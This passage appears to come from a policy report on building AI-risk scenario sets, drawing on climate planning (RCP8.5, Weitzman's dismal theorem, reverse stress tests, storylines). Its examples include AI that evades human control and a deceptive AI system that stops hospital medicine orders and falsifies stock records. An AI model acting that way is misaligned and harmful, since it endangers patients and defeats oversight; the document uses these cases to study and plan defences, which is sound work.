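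Likelihood bands, such as "unlikely" or "very likely", are easier to read, but they can conceal disagreement. In 2007, the IPCC judged that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would "likely" warm the world by 2.0°C to 4.5°C, which meant a probability of about two-thirds, and said only that higher values "cannot be excluded". Splitting the remaining third evenly between lower and higher values would give about a 17% chance of more than 4.5°C. Some of the scientists thought such warming very unlikely, which would mean a chance closer to 5%. Policymakers saw neither number and couldn't tell that the experts disagreed. Publishing both estimates with the reasons for them would have been more useful, and an AI scenario team could do this.

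Planners can also give probabilities to broad classes of futures rather than to individual stories. The IPCC describes a study of ecosystem threats that grouped climate scenarios by how much warming they produced, which avoided the need to give each emissions scenario a probability. The British AI set already sorts its scenarios into suitable groups, by whether progress slows, continues or takes off. With precise boundaries and an extra class for a complete stall, these groups would cover every possibility without overlapping.

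Suppose experts give take-off a probability of between 5% and 25%, and think that the leading systems would evade human control in 20% to 50% of take-off futures. The chance of both is then between 1% and 12.5%. That range covers every future in which very capable AI escapes control, whatever else happens in it. The numbers are invented, but the method avoids having to assign a probability to one specific future, and it shows that two things must both happen. It would also let the office keep numbers out of its narratives while giving departments some idea of the odds.

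### Asking what probability would change the decision

Lempert and colleagues suggest starting from the policy instead of the forecast. In the usual approach, which they call "predict-then-act", experts first agree on probabilities and then look for the best policy. In their alternative, planners first find the futures in which a promising policy performs badly, as in scenario discovery. They then ask how likely those futures would have to be for another policy to be the better choice.

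One study of a strategy for reducing emissions shows how probable drastic climate damage and highly variable weather would have to be to justify abandoning it. The choice of near-term strategy depended almost entirely on those two uncertainties, so experts didn't need to agree about the others. Sometimes they need to agree on even less. One policy may be better than another as long as a strong climate response is more likely than a weak one, whatever the exact probabilities.

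The same approach makes the disagreement about AI easier to handle. Suppose a government would fund an emergency plan if the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity were above 1%. The median estimates in the 2022 tournament, 2.1% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts, would both justify the plan. If the threshold were 5%, only the experts' estimate would justify it, and the government would have good reason to find out why the two groups differ.

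Using a threshold doesn't remove probability from the decision, because somebody still has to judge whether the threshold has been passed, but that is easier than agreeing on an exact figure. *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* (2020), a reply to the idea of putting probabilities on climate scenarios, argues that methods of this kind can also reduce delay. Governments can take the preparatory steps they need now and leave room to change course later, without first agreeing on which future is most likely.

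Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on subjective choices, including which futures and policies analysts consider. They think predict-then-act works better when scientists understand the limits of a problem well, or when there are few ways to hedge against several dangers at once.

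## Why rare severe outcomes drop out, and how to keep them in

A government can ask how likely a catastrophe would have to be to change its plans only if that catastrophe is among the scenarios it considers. A severe scenario can be dropped at five points between the first planning meeting and the day an official tests a policy. This can happen without anyone deciding to ignore disasters, because people remove severe scenarios when they try to keep the set short, consistent or believable.

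### Where severe scenarios disappear

The scope of the exercise can exclude a disaster before anyone writes a scenario. An end date of 2030 leaves out anything later, and the worst harms of the British Take-Off scenario appear only in its outlook to 2040. The Government Office for Science also explains that each scenario focuses on the most pressing issues, to keep the text short, and that some important issues may appear in none of them. So a danger's absence doesn't mean that the office considered and rejected it.

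Next, the consistency test can remove severe combinations along with nonsensical ones. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, excluded every slow-moving world with unsolved alignment. Disasters are especially likely to be removed because they often require several unusual things to happen together, and a sceptic has to reject only one pair to rule out the whole combination. Experts may then vote out a severe scenario that passed the test.

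Review can weaken a scenario without removing it. For example, a draft might say that hospitals can't order medicines for eight days and 400 patients die. If one reviewer asks for evidence for the 400 deaths and a ministry objects to the eight days, the final version may warn only of "possible disruption to supply chains". An emergency planner can't use that to decide how much medicine to store. The British scenarios went through expert workshops and peer review, and readers can't tell from the finished text whether an earlier draft went further.

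Finally, users choose which scenarios from the set to use. The British health department kept Take-Off as one of its three scenarios and extended all three further into the future, to test the health system under more extreme conditions. Another department could just as easily have dropped Take-Off because its minister found it embarrassing, and kept the other four.

These losses compound. If a severe scenario had an 80% chance of being kept at each of the five steps (an invented figure), it would have only a 33% chance of being kept through all five.

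### How a vote can remove a catastrophe

Suppose 20 experts each vote for five of 13 candidate scenarios, and the five scenarios with the most votes are kept. Those five get 14, 13, 12, 11 and 10 votes. A scenario in which AI causes a catastrophe gets 6 and drops out, although 30% of the experts chose it.

Disasters could still be left out even if most of the experts wanted one in the set. Suppose 17 of them each vote for a disaster, but they split 6, 6 and 5 among a rogue AI system, a cyberattack and an engineered pandemic, and none of the three gets enough votes to be included. An expert who picks scenarios one by one also can't know which others will win, so she can't tell whether her choices will make the set more diverse.

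A different voting rule, such as the single transferable vote that Ireland uses to elect its parliament, would help. Each expert would rank the scenarios in order of preference. With 20 experts and five places, any scenario that four experts ranked first would be certain of a place. The six experts in the example could have kept the catastrophe in the set if they had ranked it above their other choices.

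Voting doesn't always remove the severe cases. In 2023 the British experts kept both "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", and the office later merged the two into "Take-Off". But this depended on the panel, since the published method didn't require it to keep a severe scenario.

### What a missing catastrophe does to expected harm

To calculate expected harm, a planner multiplies the probability of each outcome by the size of its harm and adds up the results. Suppose a government faces three possible outcomes, with invented figures:

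| Outcome | Probability | Harm | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor disruption | 60% | £1 billion | £0.6 billion |
| Serious disruption | 39% | £5 billion | £1.95 billion |
| Catastrophe | 1% | £1,000 billion | £10 billion |

The catastrophe accounts for 80% of the £12.55 billion in expected harm, so if the scenario set leaves it out, the government will see only about a fifth of the total. Not every catastrophe would account for so much. If the probability of this one were 0.1%, with the difference added to the probability of serious disruption, its share would be only 28%.

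The point beyond which disasters are too unlikely to matter to a planner depends on how quickly their probabilities fall as the harm grows. Suppose a harm of £100 billion has a probability of 1%, and the probability halves each time the harm doubles. Each step then adds another £1 billion to the expected harm, so the total grows without limit. If the probability instead falls to a quarter each time, the steps add £1 billion, £0.5 billion, £0.25 billion and so on, and the total never exceeds £2 billion.

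Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, gives conditions under which the sum never settles. The argument concerns the tail of a probability distribution, the far end where the extreme outcomes lie. In a fat tail, probabilities shrink more slowly than exponentially. The argument has four steps:

1. People value extra consumption more when they are poorer. If *C* is future consumption as a multiple of today's, an extra unit is worth *C*^(−*η*), where *η* measures aversion to risk. With *η* = 2, an extra pound is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to someone who has 1% left.
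2. Suppose the logarithm of *C* follows a bell curve, and economists know its mean *μ* and its spread *s*. The expected value of an extra unit in the future is then exp(−*δ* − *ημ* + ½*η*²*s*²), where *δ* is the rate at which people discount the future. This number is finite.
3. Now suppose nobody knows *s*, so economists have to estimate it from a limited number of observations. Allowing for errors in that estimate turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which can look almost identical in the middle but has fat tails.
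4. As the logarithm of consumption falls, the value of an extra unit grows exponentially, while the probability shrinks much more slowly. The expected value is therefore infinite, however many observations there are.

An infinite value is no use to a policymaker, so Weitzman sets a floor below which consumption can't fall. The floor depends on how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction, which nobody knows. If that value is about 100 times consumption per person, a rough estimate for a single human life, the floor is 1% of today's consumption. If it is 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1%. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" is that the expected value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as the value society places on its own survival does.

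The theorem assumes that losses are potentially unlimited, that people are strongly averse to them, and that people have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data. The model has only two periods, the present and about two centuries from now, so it understates people's ability to learn and adapt in between.

### Nordhaus's objection

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) calls these assumptions very strong. If losing all consumption is infinitely bad, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it will hit the Earth, and no real society would do that. Nordhaus prefers to treat such a loss as extremely but not infinitely bad.

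Fat tails alone aren't enough either, because the sum can still settle, as it does in the example where the probability falls to a quarter each time the harm doubles. Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 to find out how fat the tail of economic disasters is. A lower "Pareto parameter" means a fatter tail. Nordhaus calculates that with a parameter of 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4 for the theorem to apply, which is higher than economists normally observe.

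That threshold appears to be too high by one. Nordhaus's chart derives the parameter from the share of declines that exceed a given size, and with that definition the expected value becomes infinite once risk aversion reaches 3, which is still above the value of 2 that Weitzman uses. But for declines of more than 70%, Nordhaus estimates a parameter of 2.36, give or take 0.75, which leaves little or no margin. The data also come from countries that collapsed while most of the world did not, so they are a weak guide to a disaster that affects every country at once.

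Nordhaus's earlier paper *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) likewise concludes that the theorem doesn't apply to a wide range of uncertain situations. Neither paper recommends ignoring extreme events. In 2010, Nordhaus listed "robotic enslavement" with asteroids, earthquakes and financial meltdowns as reasons to pay careful attention to extreme events.

Nordhaus also objects that the theorem contains no policies, and this objection matters more for scenario planning. If nothing can stop the worst asteroids, they don't affect the choice between policies, however much harm they would do. The same is true of an AI catastrophe that no available decision could prevent or soften.

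Nordhaus also suggests a test that planners can use without settling the argument. Suppose a building code keeps houses 100 metres from a fault to allow for the worst earthquake in 100 years. The analyst repeats the calculation for the worst earthquake in 1,000 years, then 10,000, and so on. If the distance barely changes, she can stop. If it rises to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, the decision depends heavily on the extreme cases.

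A hospital planner could do the same for a failure of the AI that orders medicines. A one-day failure might require printed order forms, a one-week failure extra stock, and a one-month failure staff who can order by hand. If a three-month failure requires no further preparation, she doesn't need a scenario for it.

For AI, Weitzman's warning that limited data reveal little about extremes is more useful than his infinite sum. There are no past transitions to go by, so a planner who leaves out the worst cases because they contribute little to expected harm is assuming a thin tail without evidence.

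### Five ways to keep severe cases

Planners can keep severe cases in a scenario set in several ways. The table shows the extra work each one adds for a government that already tests 20 policies against five scenarios, which takes 100 checks.

| Method | How it works | Extra work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved place | At least one scenario must be severe, whatever the vote | 20 checks for a sixth scenario; none if it replaces another | A more popular scenario may lose its place |
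| Variants | A core scenario has more extreme versions | 40 checks for two variants | Readers may stop at the core scenario |
| Shocks | The same sudden events strike in every scenario | 300 checks for three shocks | Teams may choose mild shocks |
| Separate annex | Extreme cases have their own document | None until somebody opens it | Most users can ignore it |
| Reverse stress test | A team starts from a failure and looks for causes | 20 sessions, one for each policy | It is slow, and the results apply to one plan |

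Reserving a place for a severe outcome gives the strongest protection, but another scenario has to be dropped. In the hypothetical vote, the catastrophe would replace a scenario that half of the experts had chosen. The team should also define "severe" before it starts writing, or it may fill the place with a milder outcome, such as a bad recession.

The OECD paper by Hobbs and colleagues adds AGI and Superintelligence as variants of its Progress Accelerates scenario, which lets readers consider more extreme AI without learning a new scenario. But the executive summary describes only the four core scenarios, so a minister who reads no further won't see Superintelligence named. A variant also inherits the assumptions of its core scenario, so anyone studying a disaster in a world of slow AI progress has to attach it to a slow scenario.

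An annex gives writers more freedom, because a disaster doesn't have to fit into a broader story about jobs and public services. They can also restrict who sees it, which may be necessary for a detailed account of a biological attack. But separate documents tend to have different readers, as the two Canadian sets probably do.

For a set that serves a whole government, reserving a place for a severe case seems worth the drawbacks, because it is the only one of these methods that puts such a case in front of every user. Departments that run essential services should add a reverse stress test, since a shared scenario can't include every service's weak points.

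### The British guidance on shocks

The Government Office for Science recommends shocks as a way to prepare for "low probability, high impact events". A team chooses a shock and asks whether it would make some scenarios more likely, how it would change conditions in the team's field, and what contingency plans would help. The guidance distinguishes three types and gives an example of each:

| Type of shock | The office's example |
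|---|---|
| A policy that people expect to work fails | Agreed checks and guardrails fail because nobody can evaluate "general intelligence" in every use |
| A trend that people expect to continue stops | Big technology companies fall behind the leading developers and don't catch up |
| Something happens that people don't expect | The whole world supports industry safety standards |

The failed guardrails could plausibly lead to a disaster. This example also fills a gap in the scenarios, which leave out new British policies and so can't show what happens when one fails. The change among technology companies might be good or bad for Britain, depending on who overtakes them.

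The guidance's only example of an unexpected event is good news. A pleasant surprise can be worth testing, since a department that had built an expensive national system for checking AI might find that it had duplicated an international one. But a team that follows the guidance closely could complete the exercise without considering a disaster. The office could fix this by adding a harmful example, such as an AI system that shuts down the payments network for a week.

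Applying one shock to several scenarios can show how its severity depends on the scenario. Suppose a foreign supplier cuts off a hospital's AI ordering system overnight. In Slow Burn, AI has little autonomy, so the staff probably still know how to order medicines. In Open Frontier, the hospital could switch to a model that anyone can download. The shock looks like an emergency only in Transformation Economy, where two American companies control the leading systems and people no longer supervise most tasks, so there may be neither a good replacement nor anyone who can do the work.

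### Starting from the failure

In a reverse stress test, a team assumes that its plan has failed and works backwards to identify possible causes. Bank supervisors ask banks to do this for their own collapse. The method resembles scenario discovery, but it needs no simulation, only people who know how the service works.

As an example with invented figures, suppose a health department starts from the outcome of hospitals running out of essential medicines. The hospitals hold ten days of stock. The team estimates that staff would take four days to notice that the AI system had stopped placing orders, and another nine to start ordering by hand. Deliveries would resume after 13 days, so hospitals would be without these medicines for three days.

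The team then lists what could stop the orders: a deceptive AI system, criminals, a faulty software update or a foreign supplier that withdraws access. Officials may disagree strongly about the first, but they don't have to settle that argument. If staff practised ordering by hand and could start within five days instead of nine, deliveries would resume on day nine, before the stock ran out, whichever cause had stopped the orders.

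Sometimes the cause does matter. A deceptive system might falsify the stock records, so that staff took eight days to notice instead of four. Even with the faster switch, deliveries would resume on day 13 and the three-day gap would return, so the department would also need somebody to count the boxes on the shelves. An official who had never read a scenario like Take-Off might not think of that, which is why a reverse stress test works best alongside scenarios.

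### Objections to including extreme cases

Sceptics point out that people can imagine any number of catastrophes. If a tiny probability of enormous harm is enough to include one scenario, the planner has no grounds to exclude the next. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an example in which a stranger demands a woman's wallet and promises her a vast reward later. If she judges only by expected value, he can always promise enough to outweigh her doubts.

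This is a good argument against admitting scenarios just because their imagined harm is huge. It's much weaker against a scenario like Take-Off, which has a specific causal path. Specialists can examine each step, from the hidden goals to the control of critical systems, and say which they doubt. They can't do that with a story in which AI discovers unknown physics and destroys the planet overnight.

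Extreme cases can also take time away from more likely harms. A workshop that spends its morning on rogue superintelligence has less time for benefit claimants a faulty system has wrongly rejected. This is a good reason to limit the number of severe scenarios. The problem is smaller when the same measure helps with both kinds of harm. For example, practice in ordering by hand also helps in an ordinary computer failure. Where the measures differ, departments have to compare them openly, which they can't do if the severe case is missing.

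The opposite happens too, since everyday harms crowd out attacks on infrastructure in the scenarios from Policy Horizons Canada.

Officials may also dismiss the whole set if one scenario reads like science fiction. The Government Office for Science seems aware of this, since it says that getting value from scenarios requires "suspending disbelief" to some extent. But what sounds like fiction changes quickly. The office's figure for software tasks rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. An accurate description of 2026 systems, written in early 2024, might well have seemed fanciful to officials.

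Writers can make a severe scenario easier to accept by separating its effects from its cause. Most officials can picture a week without electronic payments, even if they doubt that an AI system would deliberately cause it. Writers can describe that week in detail, state the possible causes briefly, and leave out dramatic touches such as leaked memos.

### A rule for deciding what gets in

A severe scenario should get into the set if it passes three tests:

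1. It has a causal path from the present to the harm, and specialists can defend each step.
2. Its harm exceeds a threshold that the team set in advance, such as 1,000 deaths or a week without an essential service for a million people.
3. It would change at least one decision that the users of the set can make.

Here is how the rule might apply to five candidates:

| Candidate | Causal path | Enough harm | Decision it would change | Result |
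|---|---|---|---|---|
| A deceptive AI system stops medicine orders nationwide for two weeks | Yes | Yes | Whether to keep staff who can order by hand | Include |
| Terrorists download expert-level AI and make a biological weapon | Yes | Yes | Whether monitoring a few companies is enough | Include |
| Faulty AI sets unfair insurance premiums | Yes | No | How to regulate insurers | Leave to the ordinary scenarios |
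| AI discovers unknown physics and destroys the planet overnight | No | Yes | None | Exclude |
| A superintelligence that nobody can control kills everyone | Disputed | Yes | None for a hospital; for a national government, whether to allow anyone to build it | Depends on the user |

The rule sets no minimum probability, because whether an outcome met the minimum would depend on which expert the team asked. Financial Express' *AI and 2030* reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said there was effectively no chance of AI ending the world by 2030. The two statements cover different periods, but that probably explains little of the gap. With a 1% minimum, a team would include extinction if it asked Hubinger but not if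 it asked Huang.

Planners should apply the rule before the experts vote. One severe case that passes gets the reserved place, and the experts vote on the rest of the set. If several cases pass, planners should give the reserved place to the one that requires preparations the other scenarios don't. The others that passed can become variants or go into an annex.

The causal-path test could still exclude a real danger that nobody can yet explain. Reverse stress tests offer some protection, because a hospital that can order medicines by hand can also cope with some failures that nobody foresaw. The team should also publish the cases it rejected and the test each one failed. If researchers later supply a missing step in the causal path, the next team will know which scenario to reconsider.

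## What climate planning did with extreme scenarios

Climate researchers have included a severe scenario in every main set since 2000, so their experience shows how such scenarios can be misread. Many users took the severe scenarios for forecasts. Another kind of extreme, in which the climate reacts more strongly than scientists expect, got much less attention.

### From 40 scenarios to seven

The IPCC's scenarios of 2000 started from four narratives about how population, wealth, technology and cooperation might develop. Six modelling teams turned these into 40 scenarios with figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Climate models take too much computing time to run for all 40, so the IPCC chose six as illustrations. The one with the highest emissions, A1FI, combined fast economic growth with heavy use of coal, oil and gas.

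The next set was meant to save time. Until then, climate modellers had to wait for the emissions scenarios, and researchers who studied the effects on farms or coasts had to wait for the climate modellers. So researchers picked four "representative concentration pathways" (RCPs) from existing scenarios. Each pathway specifies how much greenhouse gas the air will contain over time, but not what kind of society emitted it. The number in each name (RCP2.6, RCP4.5, RCP6.0 and RCP8.5) is the extra energy that the gases would trap in 2100, in watts per square metre.

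While climate modellers ran the four pathways, other teams wrote five narratives about society, the "shared socioeconomic pathways" (SSPs). They include sustainability (SSP1), regional rivalry (SSP3) and fossil-fuelled development (SSP5). Each scenario combines a narrative with a level of trapped energy. SSP5-8.5, for example, reaches 8.5 watts per square metre through fossil-fuelled development. In the sixth Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP6), research groups run the same experiments on different climate models. Its organisers chose eight of these scenarios and gave four of them priority.

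The current set, for CMIP7, has seven scenarios. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* that the number is strictly limited by the resources needed to run the models and store their output. Kikstra, Högner and colleagues (2026) report in *CMIP7-ScenarioMIP emissions set and probabilistic climate outcomes* that the teams selected the seven from around 90 candidates.

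The seven scenarios are named for their emissions: High, High-to-Low, Medium, Medium-to-Low, Low, Very Low and Low-to-Negative. High and High-to-Low follow roughly the same path until mid-century and then separate, much like the AI scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, which branch into different endings.

Climate planners also have a firmer basis than AI planners for deciding when two scenarios are too similar. For CMIP6, researchers proposed a gap of 0.25 to 0.3°C between scenarios, because model results for closer ones are hard to tell apart. Nobody can say how far apart two AI scenarios have to be on a five-point security scale before the difference matters.

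The table compares the highest scenario in each generation. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) runs all four through the same simple climate model, so the differences come from the emissions.

| Set | Highest scenario | Median warming by 2100 | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios of 2000 | A1FI | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.1°C |
| Concentration pathways | RCP8.5 | 4.9°C | 3.7–6.5°C |
| CMIP6 | SSP5-8.5 | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.2°C |
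| CMIP7 | High | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |

### How a worst case became "business as usual"

Researchers chose RCP8.5 as a high-end case. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, place it at around the 90th percentile of the scenarios without climate policy that were available at the time. In RCP8.5, emissions triple and coal use grows fivefold by 2100. This seemed more plausible when the pathway came out in 2011, because emissions had risen by 30% in a decade and clean energy was still expensive.

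Many scientists and journalists nevertheless presented RCP8.5 as "business as usual", the path the world would follow if governments did nothing. The confusion is understandable, because the IPCC's first set, in 1990, had included a scenario with that name and fairly high emissions, and RCP8.5 was the only one of the four new pathways that came from a scenario without climate policy. Some other scenarios without climate policy had emissions as low as RCP4.5, but they weren't among the four.

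Criticism of RCP8.5 grew from 2017, when Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for the pathway, in which people even turn coal into vehicle fuel after oil runs short. In their 2020 article *Emissions*, Hausfather and Peters asked researchers to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome and argued that more realistic baselines would lead to better policy.

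Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended the pathway in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that it matched total emissions up to 2020 to within 1% and was the closest of the four pathways to the emissions expected under current and stated policies up to 2050. They considered its emissions in 2100 still highly plausible.

The match with past emissions is weak evidence, since pathways that will differ enormously in 2100 may have barely separated after 15 years. By the same test, two of the milder SSP scenarios fitted near-term emissions much better than SSP5-8.5 did. But the defenders were right that the planning date matters. An engineer designing a drain to last until 2050 can use a pathway that is about right until then, even if its coal use in 2090 is absurd, though the same pathway could mislead someone planning for the end of the century.

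In its 2021 report, the IPCC called the likelihood of emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 low. Yet Pielke, in *How to Understand the New IPCC Report*, counted these two scenarios in over 40% of the report's references to scenarios, up from about 30% for the most extreme scenario in the 2013 report. Pielke, a longstanding critic of how climate researchers use scenarios, sees an "apocalypse bias" in this. In *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*, Pielke (2026) also quotes two prominent American scientists, one of them president of the National Academy of Sciences, who wrote in 2021 that describing RCP8.5 as business as usual "remains 100% accurate".

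### What was wrong with the label, and what was wrong with the use

Counting mentions doesn't show that anyone misused the scenario. RealClimate's *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), a post on a blog written by climate scientists, defends several uses that don't depend on how likely the emissions are. For example, the IPCC wanted to describe a world 4°C warmer, whenever that might happen, and in practice only SSP5-8.5 supplied enough model runs that got that hot. A large rise in greenhouse gases also makes their effect easier to distinguish from natural variation.

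Problems arise when people use the same runs to say what will probably happen. RealClimate reports that banks and consultants have treated CMIP6 projections as predictions, and that adaptation planners have often assumed that particular pathways were the most likely.

The wrong label also distorts estimates of progress. Warming by 2100 is about 1.7°C higher under SSP5-8.5 than under a continuation of today's policies. If SSP5-8.5 was where the world had been heading, that whole difference is due to climate policy and clean technology. Hausfather and colleagues instead compare today's policies with the average of the older no-policy scenarios and find an improvement of about 0.7°C, less than half as much, though they stress that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise.

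Hausfather and colleagues blame a breakdown in communication between the people who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. The name probably made this worse, because "8.5" means something to a physicist, but a city engineer couldn't tell from it that the pathway came from the top of a range. Climate modellers can also work from the gas concentrations without reading about the assumptions behind them.

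In 2020, RealClimate agreed that scientists could stop saying "business as usual" but didn't think the change was very substantive. A scenario's name doesn't affect a climate model's results, but it matters to an official who reads only the name and a summary before deciding how high to build a wall.

Slow revision made things worse. The CMIP6 scenarios used historical data up to 2015, and modellers finished their runs around 2020, so some of the projected years had already passed. RealClimate says updating a set seems to take a decade, and argues that it could happen every year with enough funding.

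### What became of the highest pathway

No scenario in the new set reaches the level of RCP8.5. Van Vuuren and colleagues call the emissions of SSP5-8.5 implausible because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have introduced climate policies and recent emissions have grown more slowly. Their High scenario is meant to have emissions "as high as plausible", where "plausible" means having a non-negligible likelihood. The scenario describes a world of rivalry and trade barriers in which governments roll back climate policy, interest in fossil fuels revives and progress in clean technology slows.

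The organisers released the final data in September 2026. In the High scenario, carbon dioxide emissions are 55 billion tonnes in 2100, compared with about 126 billion in SSP5-8.5. High's total emissions from 2024 to 2100 are about half those of SSP5-8.5. Hausfather points out that this total falls between those of two mid-range scenarios from the previous set.

The retirement set off a political argument. The president of the United States said the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. Pielke wrote that the old scenarios "describe impossible futures" and that research and regulation based on them have a weak foundation. The scenario team did not go as far as calling them impossible. A scenario with a negligible likelihood can still be physically possible, and a model run at 4°C still shows what a 4°C world might look like, even if the emissions that produced it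 won't occur.

It is also unclear how firm the new upper limit is. Pielke calculates that cumulative fossil emissions in the High scenario fell by about a fifth between the April version and the final one, from 4,349 billion tonnes to 3,438 billion. The team had said the final figures would depend on further modelling. They call plausibility a subjective judgement and acknowledge that the future may fall outside their range. They give no probabilities, but expect the scenarios at the edges to be less likely than those in between.

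All seven scenarios also leave out the damage that climate change would do to harvests, health and economic growth, because other researchers use the scenarios to calculate that damage and would otherwise count it twice. The omission matters most in High, where the damage would be greatest. Its emissions path assumes that 3°C of warming has not hurt the economy, and the team accepts that the scenario is plausible only on that assumption. None of the scenarios includes the shock of a very large eruption, because they all hold volcanic activity at its long-term average.

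### Two kinds of extreme

Severe warming can come from high emissions or from a climate that reacts strongly to moderate ones. Scientists don't know exactly how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide causes, or how much of it forests and oceans will go on absorbing. Hausfather's estimates for two of the new scenarios show how much this matters:

| Warming by 2100 | Weak response (5th percentile) | Median | Strong response (95th percentile) |
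|---|---|---|---|
| **Medium emissions** | 2.2°C | 2.9°C | 3.9°C |
| **High emissions** | 2.6°C | 3.3°C | 4.4°C |

Moving from the Medium to the High emissions scenario adds 0.4°C to median warming, while moving from a weak to a strong climate response within Medium adds 1.7°C. A city that prepares for the median of High would therefore be unprepared for a strong response to Medium emissions, even though its planners think they have prepared for the worst case.

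This is why dropping RCP8.5 doesn't rule out very high warming. The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), which runs CMIP, says warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 under the new High scenario. Warming also continues after 2100, and Hausfather estimates a one-in-four chance that it will exceed 4°C by 2150 under the Medium scenario.

For years, researchers used extreme emissions scenarios partly to compensate for uncertainty about how the climate system would respond. RealClimate describes a set of ice-sheet models in which Greenland melted more slowly than satellites and other instruments had observed, even under RCP8.5 emissions. If the models are not sensitive enough, exaggerated emissions may produce a more realistic result. This can work as a stopgap, but readers can no longer tell how much of the result comes from the assumed emissions and how much from the modeled response of the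 ice. When critics then show that the emissions are implausible, the warning about the ice seems discredited too.

The new scenario set will cover more of the uncertainty about the response to emissions than earlier rounds did. In those rounds, every model used the same carbon dioxide concentrations. The organisers now want most models to start from emissions and calculate how much carbon dioxide stays in the air.

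AI scenario sets face the same choice. The pace of AI progress and the extent of its use correspond roughly to emissions, while the systems' behaviour corresponds to the climate's response. The Take-Off scenario is extreme in both respects. If officials decide in 2028 that its pace of progress was implausible, they may also stop planning for a deceptive system, although AI that improves more slowly could deceive people too.

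### Storylines of what the climate might do

Sutton (2018), in *ESD Ideas*, complained that the IPCC's reports on climate science focused overwhelmingly on likely ranges. When they mentioned extremes, they mostly described only how unlikely these were. The 2013 report, for example, rated it "very unlikely" that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the world by more than 6°C, and "extremely unlikely" that it would warm by less than 1°C. The wording is similar even though the first outcome would be a disaster and the second a relief. Sutton argued that such wording leads policymakers to ignore the disastrous outcome.

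The proposed remedy was for scientists to agree on a few physically plausible high-impact storylines. A storyline in this sense is an account of how one physical event could unfold, unlike the narratives about society in the scenarios of 2000. Each would have two parts:

1. An assessment of likelihood, which Sutton suggested setting at "very unlikely", or 0 to 10%, without trying to be more exact.
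2. An assessment of the impact if the event happens, with its own level of confidence.

Assessing an event's likelihood separately from its impact lets scientists be fairly sure about the impact even when they are unsure about the likelihood. Sutton's example is the Atlantic circulation that carries warm water north. In 2013, the IPCC judged with medium confidence that this circulation was very unlikely to collapse in the 21st century. But there was high confidence that a collapse would drastically change the climate around the North Atlantic within decades. A government can begin planning for those changes while scientists still debate how likely a collapse is.

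The IPCC's 2021 report took a similar approach to sea level. It gave a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions (SSP5-8.5), counting only processes that scientists understand reasonably well. It added that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, and 5 metres by 2150, could not be ruled out, because ice sheets might break up in ways that scientists understand poorly. The report labelled those higher figures low confidence and described the processes behind them in words.

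*The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* points out another improvement. The report gave a range of dates for each height of sea level rise, as well as the usual range of heights for each date. Suppose a port floods once the sea has risen by 1 metre. From a range of dates, such as "between 2080 and 2150, depending on the scenario" (invented dates), the manager can see how long she has to prepare, so it is more useful to her than a range of heights for 2100.

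The storyline's headline figures combine an extreme ice response with the emissions in SSP5-8.5, a retired scenario that scientists now consider implausible. The ice processes could still occur with lower emissions, but planners will need new figures for that case.

### The dispute about neglected catastrophes

Some researchers think these changes don't go nearly far enough. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues argued that researchers had dangerously neglected the possibility that climate change could lead to worldwide social collapse or even human extinction. They proposed research on how warming might cause mass deaths and how famine, war and financial crises might trigger one another, and called for an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change. Wood and colleagues (2023) focused on physical risks and proposed a "toolkit" for studying high-impact, low-likelihood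 events.

Matthew Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie replied to *Climate Endgame* that people can overstate catastrophic risks as well as understate them, and objected to its reliance on implausible emissions scenarios. Kemp and colleagues answered that the risks were neglected, plausible and safe to study. Sutton had already answered a related objection, that describing disasters is scaremongering. Fear of this charge was probably one reason IPCC authors had kept to the likely range, but Sutton thought policymakers still needed to know about severe outcomes.

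Pielke's complaint that climate research overused extreme scenarios and Sutton's that it neglected them can both be right, because they concern different extremes. Researchers constantly used very high emissions scenarios, often as if they were normal, and for a long time said little about what would happen if the climate responded strongly or abruptly. *Climate Endgame* adds a third problem, which is that researchers can know a region will be 4°C warmer without knowing whether its government will survive.

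That third gap is the hardest to fill. Climate models don't predict whether a drought will lead to war, and many societies have survived bad droughts. A team that wants to include such a chain of events has to argue for each link, as AI planners do. There is still a strong case for studying it, because the number of deaths may depend more on how governments react than on the last half degree of warming. But the result will be much less certain than a storyline about ice, and planners shouldn't present it as if it were as well supported as the physics.

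### The Thames Estuary plan

London's flood planners made good use of an extreme scenario. The Environment Agency, which manages flood defences in England, published its Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. The plan had to cover the rest of the century, but nobody knew how far the sea would rise. Building for the worst case straight away might waste billions of pounds, but defences built for the expected case might be impossible to extend later.

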